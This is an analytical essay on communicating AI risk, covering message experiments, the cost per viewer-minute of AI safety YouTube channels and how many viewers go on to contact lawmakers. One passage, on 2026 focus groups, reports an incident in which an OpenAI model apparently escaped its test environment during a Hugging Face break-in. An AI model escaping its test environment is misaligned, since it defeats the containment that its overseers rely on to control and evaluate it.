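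The study may slightly overestimate these effects. It excluded anyone who spent less than 30 seconds on an article, but the comparison group had no article to skip, so the remaining readers were probably more attentive than the people they were compared with. The length of the message probably matters too. An earlier experiment, *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI*, used a single sentence. After a negative sentence, 55% of people supported developing AI, compared with 59% after a positive one. Showing some people pictures of menacing robots from films made no difference to their opinions.

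### Jobs, children and extinction

Campaigners also want to know which message to choose. In October 2025, Trippenbach and colleagues tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. In each of 15 rounds, participants saw four randomly selected messages and chose the most and least compelling. These choices let the researchers place all the messages on one scale from least to most compelling.

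Messages about jobs scored highest, followed by those about children. The three messages about children got similar scores, which suggests that the subject mattered more than the wording. Messages about existential risk came last overall and last or second-last in most groups, though they came fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24.

This method is good at ranking messages but can't show whether any of them works, because every score is relative to the other 17 messages and there was no comparison group that saw no message. The researchers wanted to know what would make people sign a petition or contact a representative, but picking a message in a survey is much easier than doing either. Their focus groups also give reason to doubt the winning theme. Participants cared deeply about jobs but rarely connected their own job with politics, because they thought it was up to them to retrain.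 A message about jobs could therefore top the ranking but lead people to retrain rather than take political action.

Trippenbach and colleagues blame people's avoidance of thoughts about death, and also their tendency to underestimate exponential growth, which makes rapid self-improvement by AI feel unrealistic. The message test didn't examine either explanation. Roniger's results count somewhat against the first, since people who read the frightening article were more willing to read about the subject.

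A third explanation, that people have no experience of anything like an AI takeover, has better support. In *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid*, a study led by Tabi Ward, 1,794 people in the United States, Britain and Australia each read a short story about a harm such as deepfakes, biased facial recognition or the design of chemical weapons. One version of each story followed a single victim and the other gave statistics. Every story raised concern, but the ones about a victim raised it more, apparently because readers found them more vivid. The comparison between versions is more trustworthy than a before-and-after change, because readers of both versions had about the same reason to please the researchers.

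Extinction has no victims yet, which makes it hard to present in this way. But the most compelling story in Ward's study was an invented one about a future victim of a nerve agent designed by AI. So a story doesn't have to be true to be compelling, at least when readers can easily picture it.

Real events may help even more. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes two rounds of focus groups in July and August 2026. In a dial test, people turn a dial to show how they feel about a message as they hear it. The first script argued that people should worry about catastrophe because the heads of AI companies, including Elon Musk and Sam Altman, had warned of it. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives didn't.

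Between the rounds, details emerged about the Hugging Face break-in, in which an OpenAI model had escaped its test environment. Engagious replaced the executives' warnings with this story in the second script. Most participants hadn't heard about the incident, and many were horrified. The danger had seemed speculative in July, but now seemed plausible to conservatives as well as liberals.

Engagious gives no figures for the change. The incident may not explain all of it, because Engagious had no comparison group and also changed other parts of the script, for example by adding an admission that AI risk sounds like a Hollywood film. Still, Trippenbach and colleagues ran their test nine months before these focus groups, when campaigners had no such incident to describe. If they repeated the test now, the extinction message might not rank last.

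The focus groups also give reason to doubt that relying on authority works. The argument from expert opinion did worst in the AI Impacts poll. One reader suggested that this was because the text mentioned experts who put the chance of extinction at about 5%, while participants' initial estimates averaged 24%. Some participants may have sensibly moved their estimates towards the experts' figure.

### Persuaded but not mobilised

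Otto found that messages about extinction raise people's estimates of the risk, while Trippenbach and colleagues found that extinction is the least compelling theme. These findings can both be right because Otto compared people's estimates before and after a message, whereas Trippenbach and colleagues compared different messages. Suppose that 1 person in 100 would sign a petition about AI without seeing any message, 3 would after a message about extinction, and 8 would after one about jobs. The extinction message would triple the number of signatures but still be less effective than the jobs message.

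People also don't always act on the risks they believe in. This may be partly because the percentages they give in surveys aren't beliefs they live by. In the AI Impacts poll, the median respondent put the chance of disaster at 11% before reading any argument. One reader remarked that the world would probably look quite different if the typical person really expected a one-in-nine chance of extinction. Wilson cites a 2023 poll in which 22% of Americans thought extinction from AI within 50 years was at least moderately likely, while 72% worried about AI little or not at all.

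A person who believes the estimate may still have more pressing worries. The Harvard audience agreed that AI risk should be a global priority "alongside" pandemics and nuclear war, but agreeing required no trade-off because nobody asked them which other priorities they would lower to make room for it.

People also need to think that action could work. This may be why Roniger's hopeful article did at least as well as the frightening one on support for regulation, even though it raised perceived risk less.

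People can support some AI policies without believing in the risk. In the first round of focus groups, people supported six proposals whether or not they worried about catastrophe. The proposals included government testing of AI systems, compulsory reports of dangerous incidents and a way to switch AI off in a crisis. Believing in the risk also doesn't guarantee support for regulation. Roniger notes that Republicans saw more risk from AI than others did but were less supportive of regulating it. Engagious found that conservatives, who distrusted bureaucracy, liked specific measures better than "more regulation".

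How much a campaign needs people to believe that AI could cause extinction therefore depends on its goal. The public may already support safety tests and incident reports, so a campaign for these would mainly need to make people care enough to act. Messages about jobs and children could do that if they turn a private worry into a political one. A pause would require much greater sacrifices, and it is harder to see why anyone would accept them without thinking that the danger is extreme. In Roniger's experiment, support for a pause was also the policy outcome that responded most clearly to fear.

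### Do the effects last?

None of these researchers surveyed the same people again weeks or months later. Otto mentions earlier research in which about half of a measured effect tended to last, but the Observatory didn't check whether this was true for AI risk. If it was, the average rise of 6.8 points in the first surveys would shrink to about 3.4, and some of that could still be a demand effect. Roniger asked what people intended to do in the next six months but didn't check whether they did it.

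A later survey would need a comparison group even more than an immediate one, because opinions can change for other reasons in the meantime. In the Observatory's December 2022 surveys, 6.9% of Americans named AI as a possible cause of extinction before seeing any article or video. In April 2023, after months of news about ChatGPT, 12.3% of a new sample did so. A campaign that surveyed its viewers in both months could have wrongly attributed the rise to its own work.

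Brief effects can still be useful. A video released the week before a vote in Congress only needs to keep people worried long enough to call their representatives. But if the aim is to persuade people to change careers or to build a movement, an effect that fades within two weeks is worth very little.

### What a convincing trial would look like

A good trial would recruit people for a survey on general subjects, so that they didn't join because of an interest in AI. It would randomly assign some to watch a video on AI risk and others an equally engaging video on something else. It would use several videos of each kind, since one gifted speaker can make a format seem more effective than it is. Some viewers would also see a rebuttal, because they would probably come across one eventually.

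The researchers would ask people separately how likely they think the risks are, how concerned they are, which policies they support, and how important AI is to them compared with other issues. For the last of these, they could have people rank AI against issues such as housing and health care. They would need to settle the wording of the policy questions in advance, because wording can affect the answers more than the message does. In the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority*, support for federal oversight of advanced AI ranged from 59% to 78% across eight versions of the question.

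Evaluations of these messages should also measure what people understood. FrameWorks Institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) shows one way to do this. People described AI in their own words before and after reading a definition, and 21% said their understanding had changed. The two best definitions made people less likely to think of AI as conscious. A video could raise concern by making people more likely to think AI is conscious, and a survey that measured only concern would count that video as a success.

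The most important outcomes are what people do and what they still think later. Researchers could offer every participant a chance to email a representative and count the emails sent. They could then survey the same people again after a week and after three months, without mentioning the video.

Such a trial would need a large sample. For an 80% chance of detecting an effect, the number of people needed in each group is roughly 16 divided by the square of the effect size in standard deviations. To detect an effect as small as the one from Broockman and Kalla's doorstep conversations (0.08 standard deviations), a trial would need about 2,450 people in each of two groups. If a third of them dropped out before the last survey, it would have to start with about 7,350 people in total.

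Other researchers have recruited more people than this. *How do AI models persuade?* describes experiments by Britain's AI Security Institute and several universities on how chatbots change political opinions, with over 76,000 participants. The cost isn't prohibitive either. Wilson paid about $1.57 per person for three minutes. At ten times that price for half an hour, 7,350 people would cost around $115,000, not counting staff or the follow-up surveys. 80,000 Hours spent more than forty times as much on advertising and sponsorship in two and a half years.

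Even this trial would only measure how a video affects people who are paid to watch it, whereas a campaign has to find viewers first. Researchers could instead advertise a video in randomly chosen congressional districts, then compare how many letters their representatives and others received. If only one person in ten saw the video, the average effect across a district would be a tenth as large, and a survey would need a hundred times as many people to detect it. Counting letters would be much cheaper than such a survey, and would measure something that legislators notice.

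## How much attention do videos buy, and what is it worth?

A campaign that has to find its own viewers needs to know what their attention costs. In September 2025, Abramovitch and Chen tried to work this out for AI safety channels. They had in mind GiveWell, which estimates how much good donations to global health charities do and publishes its spreadsheets so that donors can change the assumptions. They started with YouTube because its data were the easiest to get.

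Abramovitch and Chen also had a stake in the answer. Chen's organisation, Manifund, funds AI safety videos, and they introduced their results by saying that it might fund more, for example through a fellowship for creators.

### How to calculate a QAVM

The method comes down to one formula:

QAVMs per dollar = (views × length × share watched × audience × fidelity × alignment) ÷ cost

The first three factors give viewer-minutes. Abramovitch wrote a script to collect views and video lengths from YouTube, and assumed that people watched a third of each video on average unless the creator supplied better data. The other three factors are matters of judgement:

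- **Audience** is 1 for a person picked at random from the world's population. It usually falls between 0.1 and 100, and most often between 1 and 10. An audience consisting only of the US president might score a billion.
- **Fidelity** covers how well the message gets across and how important it is. The average Robert Miles video scores 1. If one minute of Miles is worth two minutes of another video, the other video scores 0.5. The usual range is 0.01 to 10.
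- **Alignment** runs from −1 to 1 and measures how far the evaluator agrees with the message. Someone who mainly wants viewers to change careers, and cares half as much about pausing AI, would give a video calling for a pause 0.5.

Cost includes the creator's time, even if nobody paid for it, minus any income from advertisements and sponsors.

Abramovitch and Chen guessed that Miles's channel had cost $100,000 a year for ten years, or $1 million, and estimated that people had watched 31.6 million minutes of it, which is about 32 viewer-minutes per dollar. They gave the audience a weight of 12, largely because everyone in Abramovitch's informal survey named Miles first. With fidelity and alignment both at 1, the result is about 380 QAVMs per dollar, a high score that comes mostly from a judgement about the audience.

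Subtracting income from costs can also distort the results. *Cognitive Revolution*, an interview podcast about AI, cost about $750,000 over two years by Abramovitch's estimate and earned $500,000. Subtracting that income cuts its cost to a third, which triples its score. With another $250,000 of income, its net cost would have been zero and its score undefined. Donors benefit when a show covers its own costs, but its score is a poor guide to how much attention a donation would buy.

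### Is making videos cheaper than advertising?

Abramovitch and Chen found that good channels produce roughly 150 to 300 quality-adjusted viewer-minutes (QAVMs) per dollar, or 2.5 to 5 weighted hours. YouTube charges about $0.03 per 15-second view to promote an existing video, which is about 8 viewer-minutes per dollar. A Super Bowl advertisement costs about the same per viewer-minute. Even paying people the average global income of about $6 an hour to watch would buy 10 minutes per dollar.

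On these figures, good channels look 19 to 38 times better than paid promotion, but the comparison is unfair because only the channels' minutes are weighted. Abramovitch and Chen gave the Super Bowl's mostly American audience a weight of 3, which turned its 8 viewer-minutes per dollar into 24 QAVMs. Good channels are about 6 to 12 times better than that. Leaving out the weights altogether also makes the comparison fair. Mox advertised its fellowship with a figure of about 120 unweighted viewer-minutes per dollar, 15 times what paid promotion buys. All these ratios slightly understate the channels' advantage because they leave out the cost of making the promoted video.

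Other media can do about as well. One reader estimated that *Writing Doom*, a 27-minute short film about superintelligence by Suzy Shepherd, produced about 228 viewer-minutes per dollar. The estimate used the film's 507,000 views and assumed that people watched a third of it and that it cost $20,000, the size of a prize it had won. Otto put the Existential Risk Observatory's newspaper and magazine articles at 254 minutes per dollar. That figure relies mostly on circulation, which Otto admits may overstate readership.

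### What did AI in Context cost?

80,000 Hours has published unusually full accounts for its channel, AI in Context. Messinger, who runs the video programme, gives these figures for December 2025:

| | First video (*AI 2027*) | Second video (Grok's "MechaHitler" episode) |
|---|---|---|
| Views | 8.9 million | 2.7 million |
| Hours watched | about 1.4 million | about 419,000 |
| Average share watched | 29% | 35% |
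| Direct costs | about $50,000 | about $64,000 |
| Total cost, with staff time | about $160,000 | about $174,000 |
| Published cost per hour watched | $0.11 | $0.39 |

The second video's total cost divided by its hours watched is $0.42 per hour, slightly more than the published figure but far cheaper than paid promotion, which costs about $7 an hour. In Abramovitch and Chen's units, the first video produced about 525 unweighted viewer-minutes per dollar and the second about 144.

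Abramovitch and Chen put the cost of the first video at $126,000, which is lower than Messinger's estimate. They agree with Messinger on the direct costs but priced staff time at about $75,000, while she priced it at about $110,000. Messinger's total also depends on assumptions about staff time, including that the team worked about as many hours on the second video as on the first.

The date of the count makes a bigger difference. The first video had 5.1 million views when 80,000 Hours published its review in September 2025 and 8.9 million by December, so its views per dollar rose by about three-quarters. Older videos have had longer to collect views, so a ranking made on a single day favours them. 80,000 Hours reported in 2026 that the first video had passed 10 million views and the second 3 million.

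Spartz told Abramovitch that Species had cost about $200,000, half of which was the value of a year of Spartz's own time. Rational Animations had spent nearly $4.4 million, more than all the other channels in the comparison together. It had the most views but came eighth in viewer-minutes per dollar, with or without the quality weights. Abramovitch had first estimated its budget at about $3.5 million by taking its published grants and adding 10% for other donors. That estimate would have made the channel look about a quarter more cost-effective than it was.

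### How much is an hour of watching worth?

Whether $0.11 is a good price for an hour of viewing depends on how much good that hour does. Messinger compares it with an hour spent reading the 80,000 Hours website. Viewers are less likely than readers to be the people the charity wants to reach, and they probably pay less attention, but they are more likely to be people who would never have found 80,000 Hours otherwise. She thinks an hour of video could reasonably be worth anything from a third to a three-hundredth of an hour of reading.

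To get the cost of the equivalent of one reading hour, divide the cost of a video hour by its relative value:

- At one third, $0.11 ÷ 1/3 = $0.33.
- At one three-hundredth, $0.11 ÷ 1/300 = $33.

For the second video, at $0.42 an hour, the range is about $1.25 to $125.

80,000 Hours reports that people spent about 157,000 hours reading its website in 2024. Messinger's estimates of the first video's worth range from about eleven days to about three years of that reading. Counting views more accurately would barely narrow this range, since most of the uncertainty comes from not knowing who watched and what they did afterwards.

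Messinger says that even at the bottom of the range, the cost is on the lower end of what 80,000 Hours considers worthwhile for its programmes. As a rough check, Vasco Grilo, in a comment on 80,000 Hours' review (2025), divided the charity's total spending in 2024 by the hours people spent with its content and got $18 an hour. By that standard, the first video was worth its cost if an hour of watching is worth more than about 1/160 of an hour with the charity's other content, and the second if it is worth more than about 1/43. But the charity's spending also covers career advice and a job board, which the count of hours leaves out, so $18 overstates what its content costs and videos need to do somewhat better than these break-even points.

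### How reliable are the data and weights?

Some of the creators disputed their scores. Michaël Trazzi, who posts clips about AI on TikTok and runs a YouTube channel called The Inside View, said Abramovitch and Chen had underestimated the viewing time for the TikTok clips by a factor of about ten. He also put the cost at $8,000, for four weeks' work on a grant, instead of $24,000. With both changes, the clips produced 389 minutes per dollar instead of 18.

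Abramovitch defended the cost and raised it to $26,000, for thirteen weeks at the $2,000 a week Trazzi had asked for. Otherwise, he argued, creators could make themselves look cost-effective by not paying themselves for a while. This is fair, since a donor who wants the work to continue will eventually have to pay for it. But the correction to the viewing time matters much more, because it raises the result from 18 to about 160 minutes per dollar even at Abramovitch's cost.

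They also disagreed about quality. Abramovitch and Chen gave the TikTok clips an overall weight of 0.1 and the YouTube channel 0.2, while Trazzi proposed 1.0 and 2.7. He pointed out that the YouTube channel's second most watched video was an interview with Miles, whose own videos had a weight 60 times higher. Abramovitch replied that clips of other people's podcasts are a poor way to get a message across, and that most creators wanted him to do the analysis in a way that improved their numbers.

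Neel Nanda, who has no channel in the ranking, thought 0.2 was unreasonably low for the YouTube videos but 0.1 might be right for TikTok, where people scroll idly. Trazzi first gave the TikTok clips a fidelity score of 0.9, then halved it after Nanda objected in a single comment.

Miles thought the ranking understated his cost-effectiveness by a factor of 12.5 to 14.8. He estimated that he had received only about $300,000 in grants and that people had watched about 144 million minutes of his videos, counting those he made for Computerphile, a larger computer science channel. These figures would raise his result from 32 viewer-minutes per dollar to nearly 480.

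Part of that increase is doubtful. Chen explained that the $1 million was meant to include the value of time Miles had funded himself. Computerphile also brought its own audience and presumably had its own costs, which Miles's figures leave out. If we keep the $1 million but count all the viewing time, the result is about 144, still more than four times the original estimate.

Trazzi also found that Abramovitch and Chen had counted all 17 million views of the Future of Life Institute's YouTube channel as views of its podcast. Most of those views were for a few films about autonomous weapons and nuclear war, and the podcast had about a million. Abramovitch confirmed that he had used the whole channel and said he was waiting for the institute's own numbers. Viewers of Trazzi's most viewed podcasts watched only 12% of them on average, so assuming a third could overstate a long interview's watch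 time almost threefold.

Some channels also pay for views. Abramovitch and Chen see no problem with this, because the advertising counts as a cost. Nanda objected that people who see a video as an advertisement haven't chosen to watch it and may have little interest in it. Before it started AI in Context, 80,000 Hours promoted a ten-minute explainer on AI risk with advertisements, and a reader noticed that it had 1.1 million views but only 500 likes. The first AI in Context video had about 90 times as many likes per view. Likes aren't the only sign of interest, though, and viewers of the explainer watched almost 59% of it on average.

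### Does the hundredth minute matter as much as the first?

Viewer-minutes count an hour watched by one person the same as a minute watched by sixty people. Michael Dickens, another reader, suspected that the hundredth minute someone watches matters far less than the first, in which case the method overrates long videos. Dickens recalculated the ranking using views per dollar, and then combined views and viewer-minutes by taking their geometric mean, a kind of average that stops one very large number from dominating. These are the results for the channels whose costs appear above:

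| Channel | Cost used by Abramovitch and Chen | Views per dollar | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trazzi's TikTok clips | $24,000 | 217 | 0.85 |
| AI in Context | $126,000 | 36 | 1.55 |
| Species | $200,000 | 35 | 1.52 |
| Cognitive Revolution | $750,000, less $500,000 income | 23 | 1.02 |
| Robert Miles | $1 million | 7 | 0.21 |
| Rational Animations | $4.4 million | 5 | 0.16 |

Dickens made these calculations before Trazzi posted the correction. Multiplying the TikTok viewing time by ten would raise the clips' combined score to about 2.7, putting them first. AI in Context and Species do well on either measure, and Rational Animations does poorly on both.

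Abramovitch replied that people rarely act on a video of a minute or less, and that value rises only slightly more slowly than viewing time. Jeff Kaufman had asked whether it was better for 100 million people to watch a two-minute introductory video or for 4 million to watch an hour-long one. Kaufman preferred the short video, although the long one would get more viewer-minutes (240 million, compared with 200 million). Abramovitch wasn't sure, and said he would confidently choose the long video only if 5 or 6 million people watched it. That would be 300 to 360 million viewer-minutes, so he may value a minute of the short video up to 1.8 times as much as a minute of the long one.

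Dickens suggested that value might rise with the logarithm of viewing time, which would make a much bigger difference. Suppose that watching for *t* minutes is worth ln(1 + *t*). Two minutes are then worth 1.1 and an hour is worth 4.1, so the hour is worth less than four times as much, not thirty times. The short film in Kaufman's example would win by almost seven to one.

Spartz proposed using advertising prices to settle the matter. Long YouTube videos earn roughly $3 to $10 per thousand views, and short clips earn 10 to 100 times less. The clips are also much shorter, so these prices are broadly consistent with valuing attention by the minute. But Spartz's 40-minute video earned about $7 per thousand views and a 10-minute one earned $4, so the video that was four times as long earned less than twice as much per view. Advertising prices also reflect the chance to sell something, which may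 have little to do with whether viewers come to understand an argument about AI.

The right curve probably depends on the video's purpose. Someone who has never heard of AI risk may learn most of a campaign's message in the first two minutes, but a student deciding whether to change careers may need many hours, and Abramovitch says people often take one to three years to make a change that large. Short clips could also lead viewers to longer videos, as another reader suggested, because watching one clip makes a platform more likely to recommend others on the same subject. The figures don't capture any of this, because creators can't see how many minutes each person has watched across different videos and channels.

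### What would the next dollar buy?

Abramovitch and Chen acknowledged that they had measured averages, not what extra money would buy. For videos, the two can differ widely. When 80,000 Hours promoted its earlier explainers, it found that an extra hour of attention cost about 100 times less for a video than for an article. After including the cost of making the videos, it estimated that they were only about ten times cheaper on average, since the articles already existed.

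Once a video is finished, another dollar can only buy promotion, which yields about 8 viewer-minutes. A hit gets hundreds of viewer-minutes per dollar, but a donor can only get that rate by funding a new video, and nobody knows beforehand which videos will be hits. Messinger's team expected its first video to get between 15,000 and 50,000 views. With that many views, at the actual average of about nine and a half minutes each, an hour of attention would have cost between $20 and $68. A donor deciding in early 2025 would have been right to use those figures, which are far worse than the figure for paid promotion.

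Expectations should be higher now. Messinger had warned that later videos would probably not match the first one's unusual success. The second did well too, although each hour cost nearly four times as much. Other channels have also had hits. *Should other EA cause areas try to copy the recent success* reports that a Species video reached 8 million views in three weeks. But costs may be rising. 80,000 Hours' video team had doubled to four people by early 2026, according to its *Half-year update*, and the third video, about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, took longer to make than either of the first two.

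Jamie Harris, another reader, noted that judging video-making as a whole also means including channels that collapsed or never found an audience. Suppose, with invented figures, that a donor gives ten creators $100,000 each. One attracts 50 million viewer-minutes and the other nine attract a million each. The successful channel produces 500 viewer-minutes per dollar, but the donor's average across all ten is 59. Studying only well-known channels would give an estimate much closer to 500.

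The method can also underrate young channels. Shapira objected that Doom Debates, which ranked third from last, was investing in an audience it hoped to have later, and that any growing project looks bad in its first year. Abramovitch left out future growth because every creator would argue their channel was about to grow quickly. He preferred to give small grants and increase the ones that work. This seems sensible, as long as the next grant depends on how recent videos perform and not on an average that includes one old hit.

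### Which comparisons can the method settle?

QAVMs are most useful for comparing channels that make similar videos for similar people. If two makers of half-hour explainers share their own viewing data and price their time in the same way, the audience weights largely cancel out, and a big difference in viewer-minutes per dollar is a good reason to prefer one. When the data are estimates, even a tenfold difference could come from a mistake like the one Trazzi found. A new video that costs more per viewer-minute than advertising an existing one needs some other justification, such as a better argument or an audience nobody else reaches.

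Whether TikTok clips rank above technical podcasts depends mainly on the weights and on how quickly extra minutes lose value. Donors can enter their own judgements in the spreadsheet, but the resulting ranking will mostly reflect those judgements.

Comparing videos with lobbying or research is harder still. One reader, lilly, likened counting QAVMs to counting the bed nets a charity hands out rather than the malaria cases they prevent. Chen says he and Abramovitch are less sure of a QAVM's value than of how the channels compare, and that perhaps they should have asked grant-makers what they would pay for one. That would give a QAVM a price, but the grant-makers would have to guess what viewers do after watching.

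## What do viewers do afterwards?

The value of an hour of watching depends on what people do next. Some email a politician, donate or sign up for a course, and a few eventually change career. Emails are the easiest to count, because most people send them through a campaign's website. Several YouTube creators have promoted ControlAI's site, where visitors can write to their representatives about the risk of extinction from superintelligent AI.

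### Two videos for the same tool

On 30 May 2025 Siliconversations released *This 17-Second Trick Could Stop AI From Killing You*. The whole video was about emailing a representative using ControlAI's tool, and the host repeatedly asked viewers to do so. Viewers had sent more than 2,000 emails when the video had at most 80,000 views, which is at least one email for every 40 views.

ControlAI also worked with Rational Animations on a video that drew 1.4 million views, over 17 times as many as the other video. People who have talked to staff at both organisations believe that it led to far fewer emails. This is hearsay, and they give no number, but any total below 2,000 would mean less than one email for every 700 views.

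The 2.5% figure is emails per view, and one person can send several emails. ControlAI (2026) counted more than 160,000 messages from more than 30,000 people between December 2024 and January 2026, or about five each. If the Siliconversations viewers also sent five each, about 400 people wrote, or 0.5% of views. Five is probably too many for a single video, since regular supporters write repeatedly over months, so the number of people who wrote was likely between 0.5% and 2.5% of views.

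The request may not explain the whole difference between the videos. Siliconversations was a fairly small channel at the time, so more of its viewers may have been regulars who trusted the host. The title of its video also promised something to do, which would have attracted people willing to act. A much larger audience would probably respond at a lower rate. At a 2.5% response rate, the Rational Animations video would have produced 35,000 emails, more than a fifth of all the messages ControlAI counted in those fourteen months. A better test would be for one creator to make two similar videos, one built around the request and the other with only a link in the description.

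### How many supporters keep going?

ControlAI has also published totals for its whole campaign. Miotti, Amadori and Alfour, in *Preventing extinction from ASI on a $50M yearly budget*, give these figures for the spring of 2026:

| What people had done | Number |
|---|---|
| Joined the mailing list | 180,000 |
| Contacted a lawmaker | more than 30,000 |
| Agreed to spend five minutes a week on small tasks | about 2,000 |
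| Come to a trial event in person | dozens |

When ControlAI emails its list to ask for something, about 2% of recipients, or roughly 3,600 people, do it. Everyone on the list had already cared enough to give their email address.

The number of messages had grown from 160,000 to more than 200,000 since January, while ControlAI still put the number of people at "over 30,000". Many of the new messages may have come from people who had written before. Repeated messages are useful, but a campaign that counts only messages could think it is gaining supporters when the same people are writing more often.

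ControlAI wants to grow its base to 2 million supporters within a year, on a budget of $50 million. If 2% of them responded to each request, 40,000 people would write, or about 90 for each member of the House of Representatives if they all lived in the United States. Miotti and colleagues think it is safe to assume that the response rate won't fall tenfold as the list grows. If it did, each member would hear from about nine people.

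*Talking to Congress* cites a survey of congressional staffers in which 70% of offices said that fewer than 50 personalised messages could win over an undecided member. But an email that takes 17 seconds can't be very personal, so the ease that gets people to send it may also make it less persuasive.

ControlAI says on its website, *Superintelligent AI*, that lawmakers support its campaign partly because of messages from the public. *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach* (lgonza, 2026) reports that British subscribers sent more than 10,000 emails, and roughly estimates that these persuaded five to ten lawmakers to sign ControlAI's statement. That is one signature for every 1,000 to 2,000 emails, so at the same rate the Siliconversations video would have led to one or two signatures. By comparison, about half of the lawmakers who met ControlAI's staff, online or in person, went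 on to sign. The paper's two authors belong to a group that works with ControlAI, which also commented on their draft, but they estimate that the emails had only a small effect.

### What should a video ask for?

*Stop chasing views* (2026), by the founder of a teaching organisation called Lens Academy, began as advice to the creators at the "Plz Don't Kill Us" bootcamp. It argues that creators should judge themselves by how many people follow their links each month. A video can simply inform people, ask them to act immediately, such as by signing a letter, or send them to a course. The paper favours the course, arguing that someone who has spent 25 hours on the subject is more likely to keep writing letters and donating than someone who has just watched a video.

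Lens Academy offers such a course, so its founder has a stake in the answer. People who finish 25 hours of study were probably keener than most to begin with, so their later letters don't show that the course prompted them to write. Most viewers will never finish a course. If 400 of 80,000 viewers started one and 80 finished it, each of the 80 would have to send 25 emails to match the Siliconversations video. The course would still be the better choice if one or two of them became good researchers, but the video would be better if Congress were voting the following week.

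The first AI in Context video ends with a section on what to do, and its description links to 80,000 Hours, BlueDot Impact and ControlAI, among others. A mixed audience may need this range, since a retired teacher and a computer science student can help in different ways. But viewers then have to choose among the options, and some will put it off and forget. With a single request, they only have to decide whether to do it now. The Siliconversations result fits this explanation, but it comes from only one video.

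*Stop chasing views* points out that a request at the start of a video will probably reduce its views but get a larger share of the remaining viewers to click, and its author doesn't know which effect is bigger. Creators could find out by trying the request at the start and later in the video, then comparing total clicks. They would need to keep the request the same, because asking for something less useful can easily raise the number of clicks.

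Few clicks on job advertisements are known to lead to jobs, which is a problem for the author's view that creators who link to a good destination don't need to measure what happens after the click. People clicked on vacancies on 80,000 Hours' job board about 962,000 times in 2024, and the charity knows of 142 people who found a job or other position there that year, or one for every 6,800 clicks. The charity thinks it may be missing up to two-thirds of placements, which would lower the figure to about 2,300 clicks per placement. These people were already looking at job advertisements, so someone who clicks on a link under a YouTube video is presumably even further from getting a job.

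### Has Robert Miles brought people into the field?

Miles's channel is useful for studying effects on careers because some of his early viewers have had time to finish degrees and find work. The best-known evidence is Abramovitch's informal poll of about fifty people, three of whom said they worked in AI safety at least partly because of Miles's videos.

Abramovitch asked people which AI safety YouTubers they watched or liked best because he and Chen disagreed about whether the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel counted as one. He wasn't trying to study careers. He met about 46 people at Mox and at a San Francisco gathering called Taco Tuesday, and messaged four acquaintances who worked in AI safety. It isn't clear how many of the 46 worked in the field, so the three can't be given as a percentage. Trazzi objected that the question favoured Miles, who for most of the previous eight years had been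 the only person regularly talking to a camera about AI safety.

In early 2021, AI Safety Support, an organisation for people who wanted to enter the field, asked anyone interested in AI safety what help they needed. In a comment on *Analysis of AI Safety surveys for field-building insights*, one of the survey's organisers estimated from when the answers arrived that half of the respondents came from Miles's audience. This seems at first to show a much larger effect.

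This suggests that Miles could get a lot of interested people to fill in a form, but it doesn't show that he had made them interested or that they later found work in the field. The same organiser remembered that somewhere between 20% and 70% of respondents wanted help that already existed but they hadn't heard of. A link to the right course or reading list might have helped these people more than another argument about why AI is dangerous.

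Videos seem less influential in other surveys. When Coefficient Giving asked people in 2023 about the main influences on their careers, no video channel was among the common answers. In a 2024 survey of effective altruists, 59% said 80,000 Hours had been important in getting them involved, more than chose any other answer. When asked about the largest influences on how much good they could do, 34% named 80,000 Hours, second to personal connections. But the charity didn't start AI in Context until 2025, so these answers mostly reflect its articles, podcast and career advice.

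These surveys all share a bias, because they only include people who became interested and stayed. For example, if a channel has a million viewers and 100 of the 1,000 people in the field say it brought them in, 10% of people in a survey of the field would credit the channel, but only one viewer in 10,000 joined. If 60 of those 100 would have found the field anyway, the channel added 40 people, or one for every 25,000 viewers.

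The problem is worse when a channel's viewers already resemble future recruits. Many people found Miles through Computerphile, whose audience Abramovitch describes as largely young people who like working through technical problems in their spare time. Plenty of future AI safety researchers would have watched such videos even if the videos had no influence on them.

A tiny success rate can still be a good result. If Miles's work cost $1 million, as Abramovitch and Chen assumed, three careers would cost about $330,000 each. Asking around San Francisco for a few days can't have turned up everyone he influenced, so the cost per career may be much lower, unless most of these people would have joined without him.

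Training programmes could get better evidence by asking all applicants which videos they had watched before first considering the field, and putting the same question to similar students who never applied. If 40% of applicants and 35% of the other students had watched Miles's videos, the videos probably made little difference. Figures of 40% and 5% would be much more encouraging, though some of the gap would still come from curious people seeking the videos out.

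### What did 80,000 Hours get for $4.8 million?

80,000 Hours spent $4.8 million on advertisements and YouTube sponsorships. It judged them by a stricter standard than most campaigns use, because it wanted to reach people who might be especially good at working on major problems.

The charity says its marketing results generally met or exceeded its expectations. Its newsletter grew from 279,000 subscribers at the end of 2022 to 563,000 two years later. Over the same period, applications for career advice rose by two-thirds, from 5,663 to 9,444 a year. Besides advertising, a new edition of the charity's career guide in 2023 and growing public interest in AI also contributed to these increases.

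Its analysis in the second quarter of 2025 still showed that attracting promising people this way cost too much, so it decided to cut its marketing budget from about $3 million a year to about $1 million. The published summary gives no cost per promising person, so outsiders can't tell by how much the advertisements missed the target.

More applicants didn't lead to more advice either. The charity held 1,423 advising calls in 2022 and 1,317 in 2024, and it says a shortage of staff is the main limit on the service's growth. When advisers are already busy, extra applicants help only if they are better than the people who would otherwise have got the calls.

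The 80,000 Hours review is the best evidence against assuming that attention will turn into recruits, but it mainly concerns paid promotion. People who choose to watch half an hour about AI risk have shown much more interest than people who see an advertisement or a sponsored mention. 80,000 Hours moved towards making its own videos after the review, so it clearly didn't conclude that video was useless. The review also didn't examine whether the advertisements made ordinary voters more concerned, which is a different goal from recruitment.

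The charity's headhunting service suggests candidates to organisations that are hiring. It carried out 491 searches between 2023 and mid-2025, and the charity knows of 24 placements in which the searches made some difference, or about one for every 20 searches. The candidates are people the charity already knows, though, and some of them may first have heard of it through an advertisement.

### The right viewers, more than once

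Trading firms have a similar recruitment problem. Abramovitch points out that Jane Street pays a lot to advertise on Patel's podcast and on Stand-up Maths, a mathematics channel. Neither has an enormous audience, but both attract people who might make good traders. Abramovitch would rather reach a poor computer science student at MIT than a mid-level property developer in Miami, though their signatures would count equally on a petition.

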